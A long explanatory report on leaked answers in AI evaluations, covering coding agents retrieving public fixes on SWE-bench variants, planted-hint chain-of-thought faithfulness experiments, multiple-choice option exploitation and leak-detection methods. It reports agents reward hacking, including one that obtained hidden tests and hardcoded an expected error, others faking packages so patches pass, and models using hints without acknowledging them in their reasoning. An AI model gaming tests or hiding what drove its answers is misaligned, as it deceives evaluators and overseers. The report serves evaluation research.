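Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But the results reflect poorly on Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, which had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro and fell from ninth of 18 model configurations to last on SWE-bench Multilingual. A more serious weakness is that the 63% figure depends on the judgement of an AI auditor, for which Jain gives no error rate. The amount of retrieval also depended on the prompt, and rose when Jain told the model to keep working without stopping.

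### Repairs to the benchmarks

The SWE-bench team has since removed later changes from its test environments, but Cursor had been using older copies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs that also excluded history from after the original issue and had no network access. The Center for AI Safety hid the history until grading and blocked GitHub. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the official copies may still contain the flaw.

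SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired version by Zheng, Shang and colleagues, blocks a list of code-sharing sites, hides leftover test files and revises 102 tasks. Its main result, as Dan and colleagues report it, is that 186 of one model's passes became failures with the leaks blocked, while 15 failures became passes. Those 15 roughly indicate how much results vary between runs, which is too little to explain the 186 new failures.

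These benchmarks had other faults besides leakage. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* dropped that benchmark because of flawed tests and contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* had withdrawn the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The faults it describes are mainly unclear instructions and tests that reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. OpenAI also notes that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Given what Jain found, some of that rise may be due to retrieval.

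The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the code history. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* adds that the firm replaced it with Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark, which takes its tasks from private code, so there are no public fixes for an agent to look up.

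Dan and colleagues, who include staff of the benchmark's maker, Scale AI, made the most thorough repair. They fixed or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, mostly for reasons other than leakage. In 22 tasks, the instructions gave away details of the tests or the solution. One task's instructions had told the agent which block of code to change, and the new version describes only how the program should behave. As a check, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve each rewritten task from its new instructions. Judging leaks was difficult here too, and engineers rejected the audit's complaints about 45 tasks. Of those complaints, 26 had alleged a leaked solution.

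In the new version, the agent can connect only to the server that runs its model. When the researchers left the network open for comparison, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. With the network closed, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. These scores aren't comparable with Jain's because the models, instructions and grading changed. They still show that current agents can do very well on such tasks without looking up the fix during the test.

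### When looking up a fix is part of the job

Cursor calls retrieval "reward hacking", meaning that the model gets the score without doing what the score is supposed to reward. A working programmer might disagree, because it makes sense to check whether somebody has already fixed a bug in public software before repairing it. A fix that the project's developers have tested is often safer than a new one, so an agent that ignored the existing fix and spent an hour writing its own would be less useful.

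Jain accepts part of this argument and says that broad access may belong in tests of how well agents use the context around a real codebase. Jarmak (2026) similarly argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that keeping solutions discussed in an issue can be valid if real work includes them, but that otherwise they change the task the benchmark measures.

Whether retrieval is legitimate therefore depends on the work the score is meant to predict. If the shop's payments fail because of a bug in a public library, and the library's developers fixed it last month, the agent should find that fix. If the bug is in the shop's own code, there is no fix to find, and a score that includes retrieval overstates how well the agent will do. Most benchmark tasks give the agent an old bug and today's internet, which resembles the first case, but people usually read the scores as evidence about the second.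 For that purpose, Rosset and colleagues' rule excludes the fix, because it did not exist when the developers needed it.

The score without internet access is also biased, because Jain's setup blocks ordinary documentation that a working programmer would have, along with the fix. A fairer test would let the agent read the web as it stood on the day of the bug report, but that is much harder to arrange than cutting off access. These audits also don't measure how often agents in real use encounter bugs that already have a public fix, so they can't show which of the two scores is closer to an agent's performance in practice.

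Some of the behaviour cannot be defended this way. One agent in Cursor's audit obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into the code. Dan and colleagues found that some agents, unable to download a missing software package, built a fake one outside their patch. The patch passed on the agent's machine but failed when the researchers applied it to a clean copy, and it would have failed for a customer too.

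## Whether models use a leaked answer, and whether their reasoning says so

When a coding agent copies a fix from the web, its transcript shows the download. Using an answer already in the prompt leaves no such record, because the model reads the whole prompt either way. Researchers therefore test whether a model uses a leaked answer by planting one and comparing the model's output with and without it.

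### The planted-hint experiment

A researcher asks a model the same question twice, first without an answer in it and then with one inserted as a hint, such as a line stating that the answer is C. If the model chose something else the first time and C the second, it has switched to the hinted answer. Another language model usually reads the reasoning that the model wrote before these switched answers, and the researcher counts how often it mentions the hint. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

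Wrong hints give clearer evidence than right ones of whether a model used the hint. A model that gives the right answer after reading a right hint may have solved the question anyway, but it would rarely give a randomly chosen wrong answer without the hint.

Suppose a model reads 100 of the shop's tickets, none of which states the cause, and diagnoses 60 correctly. The researcher adds a wrong resolution code to each ticket, always naming a cause that the model did not choose, and 38 answers move to the code. Models often vary from one run to the next, so the researcher also repeats the original tickets without any code. In this repeat, 6 answers happen to move to the same wrong causes. The code therefore accounts for about 32 of the moves:

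38 − 6 = 32

If the reasoning mentions the code in 16 of the 38 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 42%. Leaving out 6 moves that would have happened anyway raises it to 50%.

If the researcher adds the right code instead, only the 40 tickets the model got wrong can show an effect. The model may also be copying the code on the other 60, but its answers there were already right, so they don't change. This seriously limits the test, because a leaked answer in a real record is usually right.

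### Hints styled as leaked data

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) planted both right and wrong answers. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 100 problems from each of four datasets: AIME (competition mathematics), GSM-Hard (difficult school word problems), MATH-500 (advanced mathematics) and UniADILR (logic). None of the problems were multiple choice.

Some hints attributed the answer to the user's professor. Others looked like leaks, with a line headed "restricted data" that contained the answer and a reminder for a research assistant to delete the line before prompting the model. The table shows the results for the leak-style hints. The first three numeric columns give the number of correct answers out of all 100 problems, calculated from the published rates.

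| Dataset and model | No hint | Right answer leaked | Wrong answer leaked | Reasoning acknowledges the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4o | 17 | 68 | 9 | 3% |
| AIME, Gemini | 50 | 49 | 22 | 6% |
| GSM-Hard, GPT-4o | 67 | 77 | 68 | 1% |
| GSM-Hard, Gemini | 66 | 81 | 65 | 1% |
| MATH-500, GPT-4o | 77 | 89 | 77 | 0% |
| MATH-500, Gemini | 86 | 89 | 67 | 2% |
| UniADILR, GPT-4o | 31 | 69 | 36 | 1% |
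| UniADILR, Gemini | 38 | 80 | 27 | 2% |

GPT-4o solved four times as many AIME problems with the leaked answer as without it, and its reasoning almost never mentioned the leak. The acknowledgement rate is a share of all answers in the required format, including those the hint didn't change, so it isn't comparable with the 42% in the ticket example. Even if every acknowledgement came in an answer that the hint had corrected, more than nine-tenths of GPT-4o's gain would have come from answers that didn't acknowledge the leak.

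Gemini solved about as many of the 100 AIME problems with the leaked answer as without it. The paper reports that Gemini's accuracy rose from 68% to 92% with the leaked answer, but these percentages exclude responses that broke the required format. There were 27 such responses without the leaked answer and 47 with it.

Wrong leaked answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less than one might expect from how much the right ones helped. Perhaps the model checks a leaked answer against its own work and keeps it only if it seems plausible. The researchers made their wrong numerical answers by multiplying the right one by a random factor and adding a random offset, so some may have been easy to reject. They also report only whether each final answer was correct, not how many of the wrong answers were the planted ones.

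The form of the hint affected how often the reasoning mentioned it. Some of the professor's hints gave a sum that works out to the answer, instead of the answer itself. On GSM-Hard and MATH-500, Gemini's reasoning acknowledged 86% to 92% of the correct ones. The paper describes rates above 80% as the general result for those datasets, but GPT-4o's were between 7% and 39%. A model has to work out a sum before using the result, and the working tends to appear in the text, whereas it can copy a bare answer without mentioning it.

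### Answers in metadata

The planted hint most similar to a resolution code is an answer in the metadata, the structured information that accompanies a question. Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models, by Chen and colleagues, used metadata that listed the question as complete and peer-reviewed, then gave an answer and a success rate. The study's five other hints included a user's opinion, an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier and grading code that contained the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the study's finding that when a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The study also found that when further training taught models to exploit such hints, they mentioned this in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

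Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A wrong answer in the metadata changed the model's answer in 1,531 of 5,976 runs (about 26%), and the reasoning acknowledged the metadata in 69.9% of those cases. Across all the hints that Young scored, the rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% between models.

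Models often didn't acknowledge the hint in their final answer, which may be all a user sees. Using a rough keyword search, Young found some mention of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints far more often in Young's experiment (74.8%) than in Anthropic's (39%). Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the difference, but how the responses are judged also matters. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young judged the same responses in three ways and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The methods differ partly on whether the reasoning only has to mention the hint or must also depend on it, so an acknowledgement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was judged.

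### Newer models and hints that are right

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, reports that all thirty models it covers, including Claude models up to Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several versions of Gemini, sometimes switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested. This contradicts Anthropic's documentation for some later models, which said that they had largely stopped using such hints. If they had, the test would be uninformative. The newest GPT-5.6 models switched more than most, and their reasoning rarely mentioned the hint. For many of the newest models, though, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out a mention of the hint.

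The post also found that all thirty models acknowledged right hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because a model that first gets a question wrong sometimes gets it right on a second try without using the hint, and so has no reason to mention it. To reduce this effect, the post asked each model the original questions five times and dropped those it ever got right, about 41% of them. The median gap shrank to 19 points but remained for every model. Each model had few questions left for this comparison, so the consistent direction of the gap is better evidence than its size.

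Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a much wider gap. They gave DeepSeek-R1 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. Their strongest hint was a developer's note that the correct answer was A. The reasoning mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases where the note was wrong (94.6%), but in only 2 of the 146 where it was right (1.4%).

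A model might mention a wrong note because it conflicts with the model's own solution, while a right note gives it nothing to explain. DeepSeek-R1 could also solve nearly all the puzzles unaided, so right notes had almost no wrong answers to correct and would seem to have had no effect on the usual test. But Cornish and Rogers also counted how often the reasoning included a second check of the solution. On puzzles where A was correct, this happened 62.3% of the time without a hint and 45.2% with a right note. With a wrong note, it rose to 99.7%. So the right note seems to have made the model stop earlier, though neither the answer nor the text showed this.

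It's unclear whether models hide their use of hints that they shouldn't have seen. Marioriyad and colleagues found that models mentioned leak-style hints less often than hints attributed to a professor, and suggest that training discourages models from admitting that they used privileged information. But in Young's experiment, models acknowledged hints presented as coming from unauthorised access more often than any other kind, at a rate of 79.4%. The two experiments used different models and wording, and Young used only wrong hints, which models seem to mention more often anyway.

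Where the hint appears may also matter. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. For all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to follow the text when the text came from a tool. The text conveyed the user's preferences, such as their politics, rather than the answer to a question. If the result also holds for answers, the reasoning of an agent that finds a fix in a repository would be a poorer guide to whether the agent used it than these experiments suggest.

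### The same statement under different labels

In June 2026, Zhu, Li and Liu, a different team from the one behind HINDAUDIT, tested whether the label on a planted answer matters. For *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, they took 500 ten-option questions and wrote one wrong statement for each, such as "The answer is (B)", followed by the text of that option. Between versions of the prompt, they changed only the label, which was the word in front of the statement. The table shows how often each model gave the planted wrong answer.

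| Model | Correct with no statement | Planted answer, no label | Planted answer, "Instruction:" | Planted answer, "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer 80.2% of the time with "Reference:", but only 28.2% of the time when the researchers put "Reference:" inside an example. The effect therefore can't come only from the model reacting to that particular word.

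The prompt asked only for the letter of an option, so there was no reasoning to check for a mention of the leaked answer. A model that answers B after "Instruction: The answer is (B)" may also be following an instruction rather than treating the statement as evidence. That explanation fits less well when the statement is labeled "Reference:" instead.

The effect also depended on the task. On arithmetic word problems, GPT-5.5 never gave the planted answer, even when the prompt presented it as a previous solution. The researchers think that models copy an answer most readily when they can reuse it without working anything out. But in the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, Gemini's correct answers on the arithmetic problems in GSM-Hard fell from 66 to 40 out of 100 when the professor's answer was wrong.

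A planted-hint result applies only to one way of presenting the answer. A model that ignores a cause listed under "similar past incidents" in a ticket could still copy the same words from a field called "resolution".

### Answer options as a partial leak

A multiple-choice question contains the right answer along with several wrong ones. Although the right answer isn't marked, the options narrow the search and let a model test each candidate against the question. They can also contain clues about which one is right.

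Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much this helps, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They compared a model's accuracy when it sees the options before it reasons, A(MC), with its accuracy when it must answer freely, A(FT). With k options, they define exploitation as

E = (A(MC) − 1/k) − A(FT) × (k − 1)/k

Suppose a model names the cause of 60 out of 100 tickets without a list of causes, and 90 with a list of four. If it guessed on the 40 tickets it couldn't solve, it would get 10 more right, for a total of 70. It actually got 90, so E is 20 percentage points:

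(0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20

Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options first, and that the gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 can't have gained that much, because it scored 77.3% without options and so had at most 23 points to gain. Some of the gap may also come from grading. When a free answer was a number, the grading program rounded the correct answer to as many significant figures as the model had given, so a model that added unnecessary digits and got them wrong received no credit. A model picking from options can't lose marks this way.

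Working out an answer and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. In another test, researchers replaced one option with "no other option is correct", which was the right choice in a quarter of four-option questions. Most models became 2 to 15 points less accurate when they reasoned first and then saw these altered options. Harder wrong options did not reliably solve the problem.

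Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models did better than guessing. GPT-5 chose the right option for 55.7% of the questions from ARC, a school science test.

To find out how, the team read and classified 180 pieces of reasoning from three models. Some used shallow clues. One question was which item best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. One model chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a kitchen item that was also correct, this shortcut stopped working.

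More often, the models used their reasoning to recall facts, rule out false statements or try to guess the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose the wrong option. The team couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of these questions in training, although no guess repeated the original wording.

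The evidence for these strategies comes from the models' own reasoning, and the planted-hint experiments show that such reasoning can leave out what changed an answer. In one of three checks, Balepur and colleagues added obvious clues to the options, such as duplicates, and the reasoning mentioned them. They still treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence". A model could have chosen an option for a shallow reason and written down a more respectable reason instead.

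The two teams also got different but compatible results on whether reasoning makes the problem worse. Raman and colleagues compared different models and found that every reasoning model did better from the options alone than every non-reasoning model, even though all of them could write out their reasoning in that test. Balepur and colleagues compared each model with itself and found that turning on reasoning raised options-only accuracy in just 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning models' advantage may come more from how they are trained than from the reasoning they write for a particular question.

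Researchers disagree about whether it is a flaw for a model to succeed by using the answer options. Raman and colleagues consider this exploitation, because people who use these models seldom supply a list of possible answers. They want models to reason before seeing the options, and benchmarks to report reasoning and selection separately. The summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* for the 2026 ICML conference adds that the wrong option a model picks often reveals little about the mistake it made. Balepur and colleagues, who extend Srikanth and Rudinger's argument about partial inputs, reply in effect that ruling out false statements and inferring a missing question are real skills. They would fix the questions that models can solve from shallow clues and accept some of the success that remains.

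Whether to subtract the help that answer options give depends on what the score should predict, as with fixes found on the web. If users will ask open questions, Raman and colleagues are right to subtract it. But if the shop's ticket form has a menu of four causes, the engineer has those options too, and a model that uses them to rule out causes is doing the job properly.

### What a changed answer proves

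If two prompts differ only in the planted answer, and the model switches to that answer more often than it would by chance, the planted answer caused some of those outputs. The model may still be able to answer without it. GPT-5.5 usually gave the planted wrong answer when that answer had no label, but got most of the same questions right without a planted answer.

An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the model may not have used the hint, or the hint may have matched the answer the model would have given anyway, as in the bird puzzles. To test a real record in which the leaked answer is right, a researcher has to replace that answer with a wrong one or remove it.

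When the answer changes and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may have copied the answer and written a justification afterwards, or the hint may have shaped the reasoning without appearing in it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can bias individual choices in the reasoning while the text stays plausible, which makes the influence hard to find by looking for gaps in the logic.

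Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that never mentioned it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. If the hinted answer became more likely, the reasoning must have carried some of the hint's influence. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning from the run without it. The two effects were often similar in size when the hint was a professor's opinion, but the direct effect generally dominated when the answer was in the metadata. This suggests that the model took the answer from the metadata and the reasoning contributed little.

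They also sampled the reasoning many times to see whether a mention of the hint would eventually appear. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90% for one small model. When the hint was in metadata, extra attempts made little difference for most of the models. Their automated judge of mentions had a precision of only 36%, but the main results held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

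Zaman and Srivastava conclude that silence about a hint does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. It doesn't prove that the model reached its answer independently either, which matters more for leaked answers. If a model's diagnosis doesn't mention the resolution code, a reviewer can't infer that the model would have reached the same diagnosis without it. Reasoning may still show signs that the model used the answer, even if it never mentions doing so. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), 47.4% of the reasoning that models wrote with the answer in view stated that answer early, compared with 26.6% when they couldn't see it. But models often state an answer early without having seen it, so this sign can't show whether a model used the answer in an individual case.

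## How leaked answers are detected

A model can use a leaked answer without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so it is better for an auditor to start by checking the input. The easiest checks require only the records and some knowledge of how people fill them in. Others require training a model or studying the model being tested.

### Availability review

An availability review checks, for each input field, who writes it, when the system stores it, and whether anyone can change it later. For the shop's ticket at 02:20, the log line passes and the resolution code fails. The description passes only if the company kept the first version, because the engineer may add to it for weeks.

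This review can show which inputs were available when the prediction had to be made, which statistics can't. The resolution code and a log line reading "certificate has expired" may predict the cause equally well, and only their times show which of them the engineer had at 02:20. But many databases lack those times. MIMIC, for example, does not record when hospital staff entered each diagnostic code. A review of dates also would not flag a doctor's order that was on file in time, even though the order reveals what the doctor suspected.

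Late information may be harmless, so it helps to measure its effect separately from its availability. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) audits systems that search for relevant tables and texts, using two measures. The "temporal violation rate" measures the availability of late information, and the "hindsight gain" compares the quality of search results for the same requests with and without hindsight.

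### No-model scan

The next check is to search the input for the names of the possible answers. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, did this for court decisions that models had to sort by type of court, form of judgment and similar categories. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Take the first 1,500 characters of the text that the model will see.
2. Look for the name of every answer the model may choose.
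3. If any names appear, return the longest.
4. If none appears, return the most common label.

If the scan finds more than one label name, it chooses the longest, which presumably avoids errors when one label contains another, such as "judgment" and "judgment with reasons". The auditor then compares the scan's accuracy with the majority baseline. On one Dutch task, the scan was right 96% of the time against a baseline of 50%, which is strong evidence that the answer appears in the text.

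The scan takes almost no compute, but it misses a lot. Ovcharov's models read up to 6,000 characters, so the scan would have missed a name that first appeared after the 1,500th. Paraphrases are a bigger problem. On the shop's ticket, a search for "expired certificate" finds the resolution code but not the description, where the certificate "had expired", or the log line, where it "has expired".

An auditor could instead search for the two words close together. That would catch all three, but it would also flag a ticket that contains "checked the certificate, which had not expired" and gives a configuration change as the cause. Medical text produces many such false alarms. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 19% of patients' main complaints contained a diagnosis term. A patient who arrives saying that their asthma is worse has named a diagnosis without any hindsight.

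### Field-only test

A field-only test checks for leaked answers without requiring the auditor to guess their wording. The auditor trains a simple classifier on the suspect field alone, tests it on unseen cases, and compares its accuracy with the majority baseline.

Zhu and colleagues used a classifier that weighs each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is elsewhere. Given only the discharge history, it picked the correct one of 50 diagnostic groups 55.9% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a classifier given the patients' real examination results. A history that predicts the diagnosis better than the tests do may contain leaked answers, although part of the difference is legitimate, since a patient's known cancer belongs in the history. Deleting the diagnosis words barely changed the result (55.8%), so a scan for diagnosis names would have missed most of what the classifier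 was using.

The same idea works when the question itself may leak the answer. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) looks for questions in tests of visual understanding that a model can answer without the pictures. In one benchmark, VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". The method gives every question a bias score, and the benchmark's designer then decides whether to rewrite the question, vary the answers or accept the bias.

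A single accuracy figure can hide a rare leak. Suppose that 3 of every 100 ticket descriptions name the cause and the other 97 contain no clue. With four equally common causes, a classifier that read only the descriptions would get about 27 right, against a baseline of 25. An auditor could easily dismiss such a small difference. Testing one field at a time also misses cases where two fields reveal the answer only in combination.

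### Pointwise usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a measure that works case by case. The auditor trains the same kind of model twice, once with the field and once with an empty input. For each new case, the auditor looks up the probability that each version gives to the correct label:

pointwise information = −log₂(probability without the field) + log₂(probability with the field)

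With four equally common causes, the version without the field gives "expired certificate" a probability of 0.25. If the version that reads the resolution code gives it 0.95, the result is

−log₂(0.25) + log₂(0.95) = 2 − 0.07 = 1.93 bits

A field can provide at most 2 bits here, by raising the probability of the true cause from 0.25 to 1. A misleading field gives a negative value. If a reporter's mistaken theory lowered that probability to 0.05, the result would be 2 − 4.32, or −2.32 bits. A negative value can also mean that the label is wrong.

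The average over all cases estimates how much information the field carries across the dataset. On SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, the hypothesis alone carried 0.55 to 0.59 bits depending on the label, about half as much as the full input, and the premise alone carried almost none. To find which word carried this information, Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted one word at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell.

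Information is "usable" if a particular kind of model can extract it. Encrypting a ticket removes no information from it, but a model that can't decrypt the text would score close to zero. A field may therefore appear clean when tested with a weak model but leak the answer to a stronger one. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 offensive words accounted for 0.490 of the 0.724 bits that BERT, a small language model, could use. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, used another small model on the same tweets and got 0.563 of 0.649 bits. The offensive words' share was 68% with BERT and 87% with the other model, though the word lists may also have differed.

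A field with a high value can still be legitimate, because the formula doesn't include when someone wrote the field or what the test is for. The log line about the certificate would also score 1.93 bits, and the engineer was right to use it. *Data Checklist* similarly treats the result for the tweets as both desirable and undesirable, because offensive words should help identify hate speech, but a dataset that requires little else is too simple.

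*Data Checklist* therefore tests each field in several ways, including whether it is useful at all, whether the rest of the input adds anything to it, and whether it adds anything to the rest. It treats anything below 0.01 bits as zero. To run the last test on the resolution code, the auditor gives both versions of the model the rest of the ticket. If the other evidence already raises the probability of the right cause to 0.90 and the code raises it to 0.95, the code adds only −log₂(0.90) + log₂(0.95), or 0.08 bits. The code still isn't safe to leave in, because a model that could diagnose the fault from the other evidence might copy the code instead.

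The measure also depends on how confident the classifier is. If a classifier always picked the right cause but gave it a probability of only 0.40, the field would score 0.68 bits. A similar problem caused one of Zhu and colleagues' registered tests to fail. They advise auditors to compare classifiers by accuracy or by a proper scoring rule, which rewards a classifier for reporting its true confidence. The logarithmic score is such a rule, but accuracy is still worth reporting alongside it.

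The table shows the results of applying these four methods to the shop's ticket. The accuracies and probabilities are invented, based on a hypothetical archive in which the four causes are equally common and only some descriptions and logs name the cause.

| Part of the ticket | In the record at 02:20? | Scan for "expired certificate" | Accuracy from this field across the archive | Information in this ticket |
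|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description that gives the cause | No, the engineer added the cause later | No match | 70% | 1.93 bits |
| Resolution code | No | Match | 97% | 1.93 bits |
| Log line "certificate has expired" | Yes | No match | 60% | 1.93 bits |
| Log line "Cannot connect to payment service" | Yes | No match | 60% | 0.26 bits |

The two log lines come from the same field, so they have the same accuracy, and only the pointwise measure distinguishes them. Only the availability review shows that the engineer had the log line about the certificate at 02:20 but not the resolution code. An auditor who holds the availability view would keep the certificate line, while one who holds the ability view would remove it or report those tickets separately.

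### Attribution audits

An auditor can check which words drive the predictions of a model trained on the full input. A common tool for this is SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction from how the prediction changes when parts of the input are missing. Two 2026 papers from a team at the University of California, Irvine, used SHAP to look for leaked answers in hospital notes.

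*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* describes a model that used patients' notes to predict who would go home the day after planned spine surgery. Of the 1,956 patients, 438 did. Although the team had filtered the notes by date, words such as "discharge" and "dc" (its abbreviation) were among the strongest influences on the model. The team flagged words that had a large influence and also appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms. They replaced these words with a mask symbol in the training notes, left the test notes unchanged, and trained the same model again.

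| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall (share of next-day discharges the model caught) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. After masking, the model ranked patients slightly less well and missed more discharges, but its probabilities were closer to the outcomes. The team takes this as a sign that the model relied less on wording that revealed the discharge.

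That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The team did not mask random words for comparison, so masking any words might have had a similar effect. The model may also have learned to use the mask symbol as a clue, if the symbol appeared mostly in the training notes of patients who went home the next day. The test notes didn't contain the symbol, which could explain part of the fall in recall.

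The audit masks only words on a prepared list, so it leaves in any revealing word that nobody listed, however much the model depends on it. In the paper's example, the audit masks "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" but leaves "Likely home" in place.

The choice of notes may also have leaked the outcome. For patients who went home the next day, the team kept notes from the day of surgery. For the others, it dropped notes from the day before discharge onward, which would leave several days of notes for anyone who stayed a week. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes using only notes from the day of surgery. If later notes remained, they would show that the patient was still in hospital, even with discharge terms masked. An availability review could have caught this before training.

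Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) combined the notes with other hospital data in the second paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*. Before the SHAP-guided masking, their best basic model caught 51 of 70 next-day discharges and raised 17 false alarms. Afterwards it gave no patient a probability above the usual threshold of 0.5, so it predicted no discharges. Its AUROC hardly changed (0.92 to 0.91), which means it could still rank the patients, and a lower threshold might have made it useful again.

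The Brier score in that paper fell from 0.09 to 0.02, but the two figures don't seem to describe comparable groups. About 22% of patients in the first evaluation went home the next day. In the second, only about 4% can have done so, because a model that predicted nobody would was right 96% of the time. A program that gave every patient the average probability of going home would score about 0.17 in the first group and 0.04 in the second. The second paper also seems to use the same patients as the first and repeats some of its results, so it isn't independent confirmation.

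### Language-model checkers

A language model can recognise a paraphrase that a list of names would miss, so some benchmark makers use one to look for leaks. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) tests models on 188 difficult lung cases that reveal the evidence in stages. Before the first stage, a language model checks whether the patient's initial presentation gives away the final diagnosis. If it does, the model returns the revealing phrase and the system deletes it.

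The published prompt does not include the correct diagnosis, so the checker has to judge whether a disease in the text is the answer, an old condition or an early suspicion. Cao and Chen give no error rate for this step. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives its checker an easier task. The checker receives the correct answer to a mathematics problem along with a hint, and decides whether the hint states that answer or an equivalent expression. Its instructions forbid solving the problem. This check should catch "one half" when the answer is 0.5, but by design it passes a hint that sets up the whole calculation and omits only the result.

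Both checkers look for a stated answer, so they probably wouldn't flag a discharge summary that mentions black stools but never names the bleeding. They can also miss more obvious clues. When Zhu and colleagues used a language model to filter their summaries, nearly half of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word.

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2026) used both automatic and human checks to build *MMRareBench*, a set of 1,756 questions about rare diseases. A language model wrote the questions from the masked text of published case reports. An automated audit then removed about 30% of the candidate questions, and people reviewed a sample of the rest. The audit also rejected questions with formatting errors or faulty images, so the 30% is not a leak rate. Ning and colleagues don't report how many questions failed because the answer was still in the text, or whether a language model or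 ordinary code checked for this. They do keep a record of the leak checks for each question, which others could review.

### Transcript review

When an agent searches the web, the auditor also has to check the pages it fetched. Wang and colleagues used three detectors on the transcripts of medical research agents. The first compares web addresses with a list of sites that host benchmarks or exam questions. The second measures the longest run of text that a page shares with the question, as a fraction of the question's length. The third is a language model that judges whether the page gives direct evidence for the answer.

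Matching addresses alone produces many false alarms. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, it flagged 401 questions, but the language model found the answer in the fetched pages for only 34 of them. Address matching can also miss leaks on sites that aren't on the list. An earlier method that checked only for Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, would have missed the study-help page that one agent took its answer from.

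Human reviewers checked the language model's verdicts. On a smaller benchmark, it found 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, 94.85% of the cases it flagged were real leaks, but the reviewers looked only at flagged cases, so nobody knows how many it missed. Cursor published even less about the accuracy of the AI auditor that judged its coding agents.

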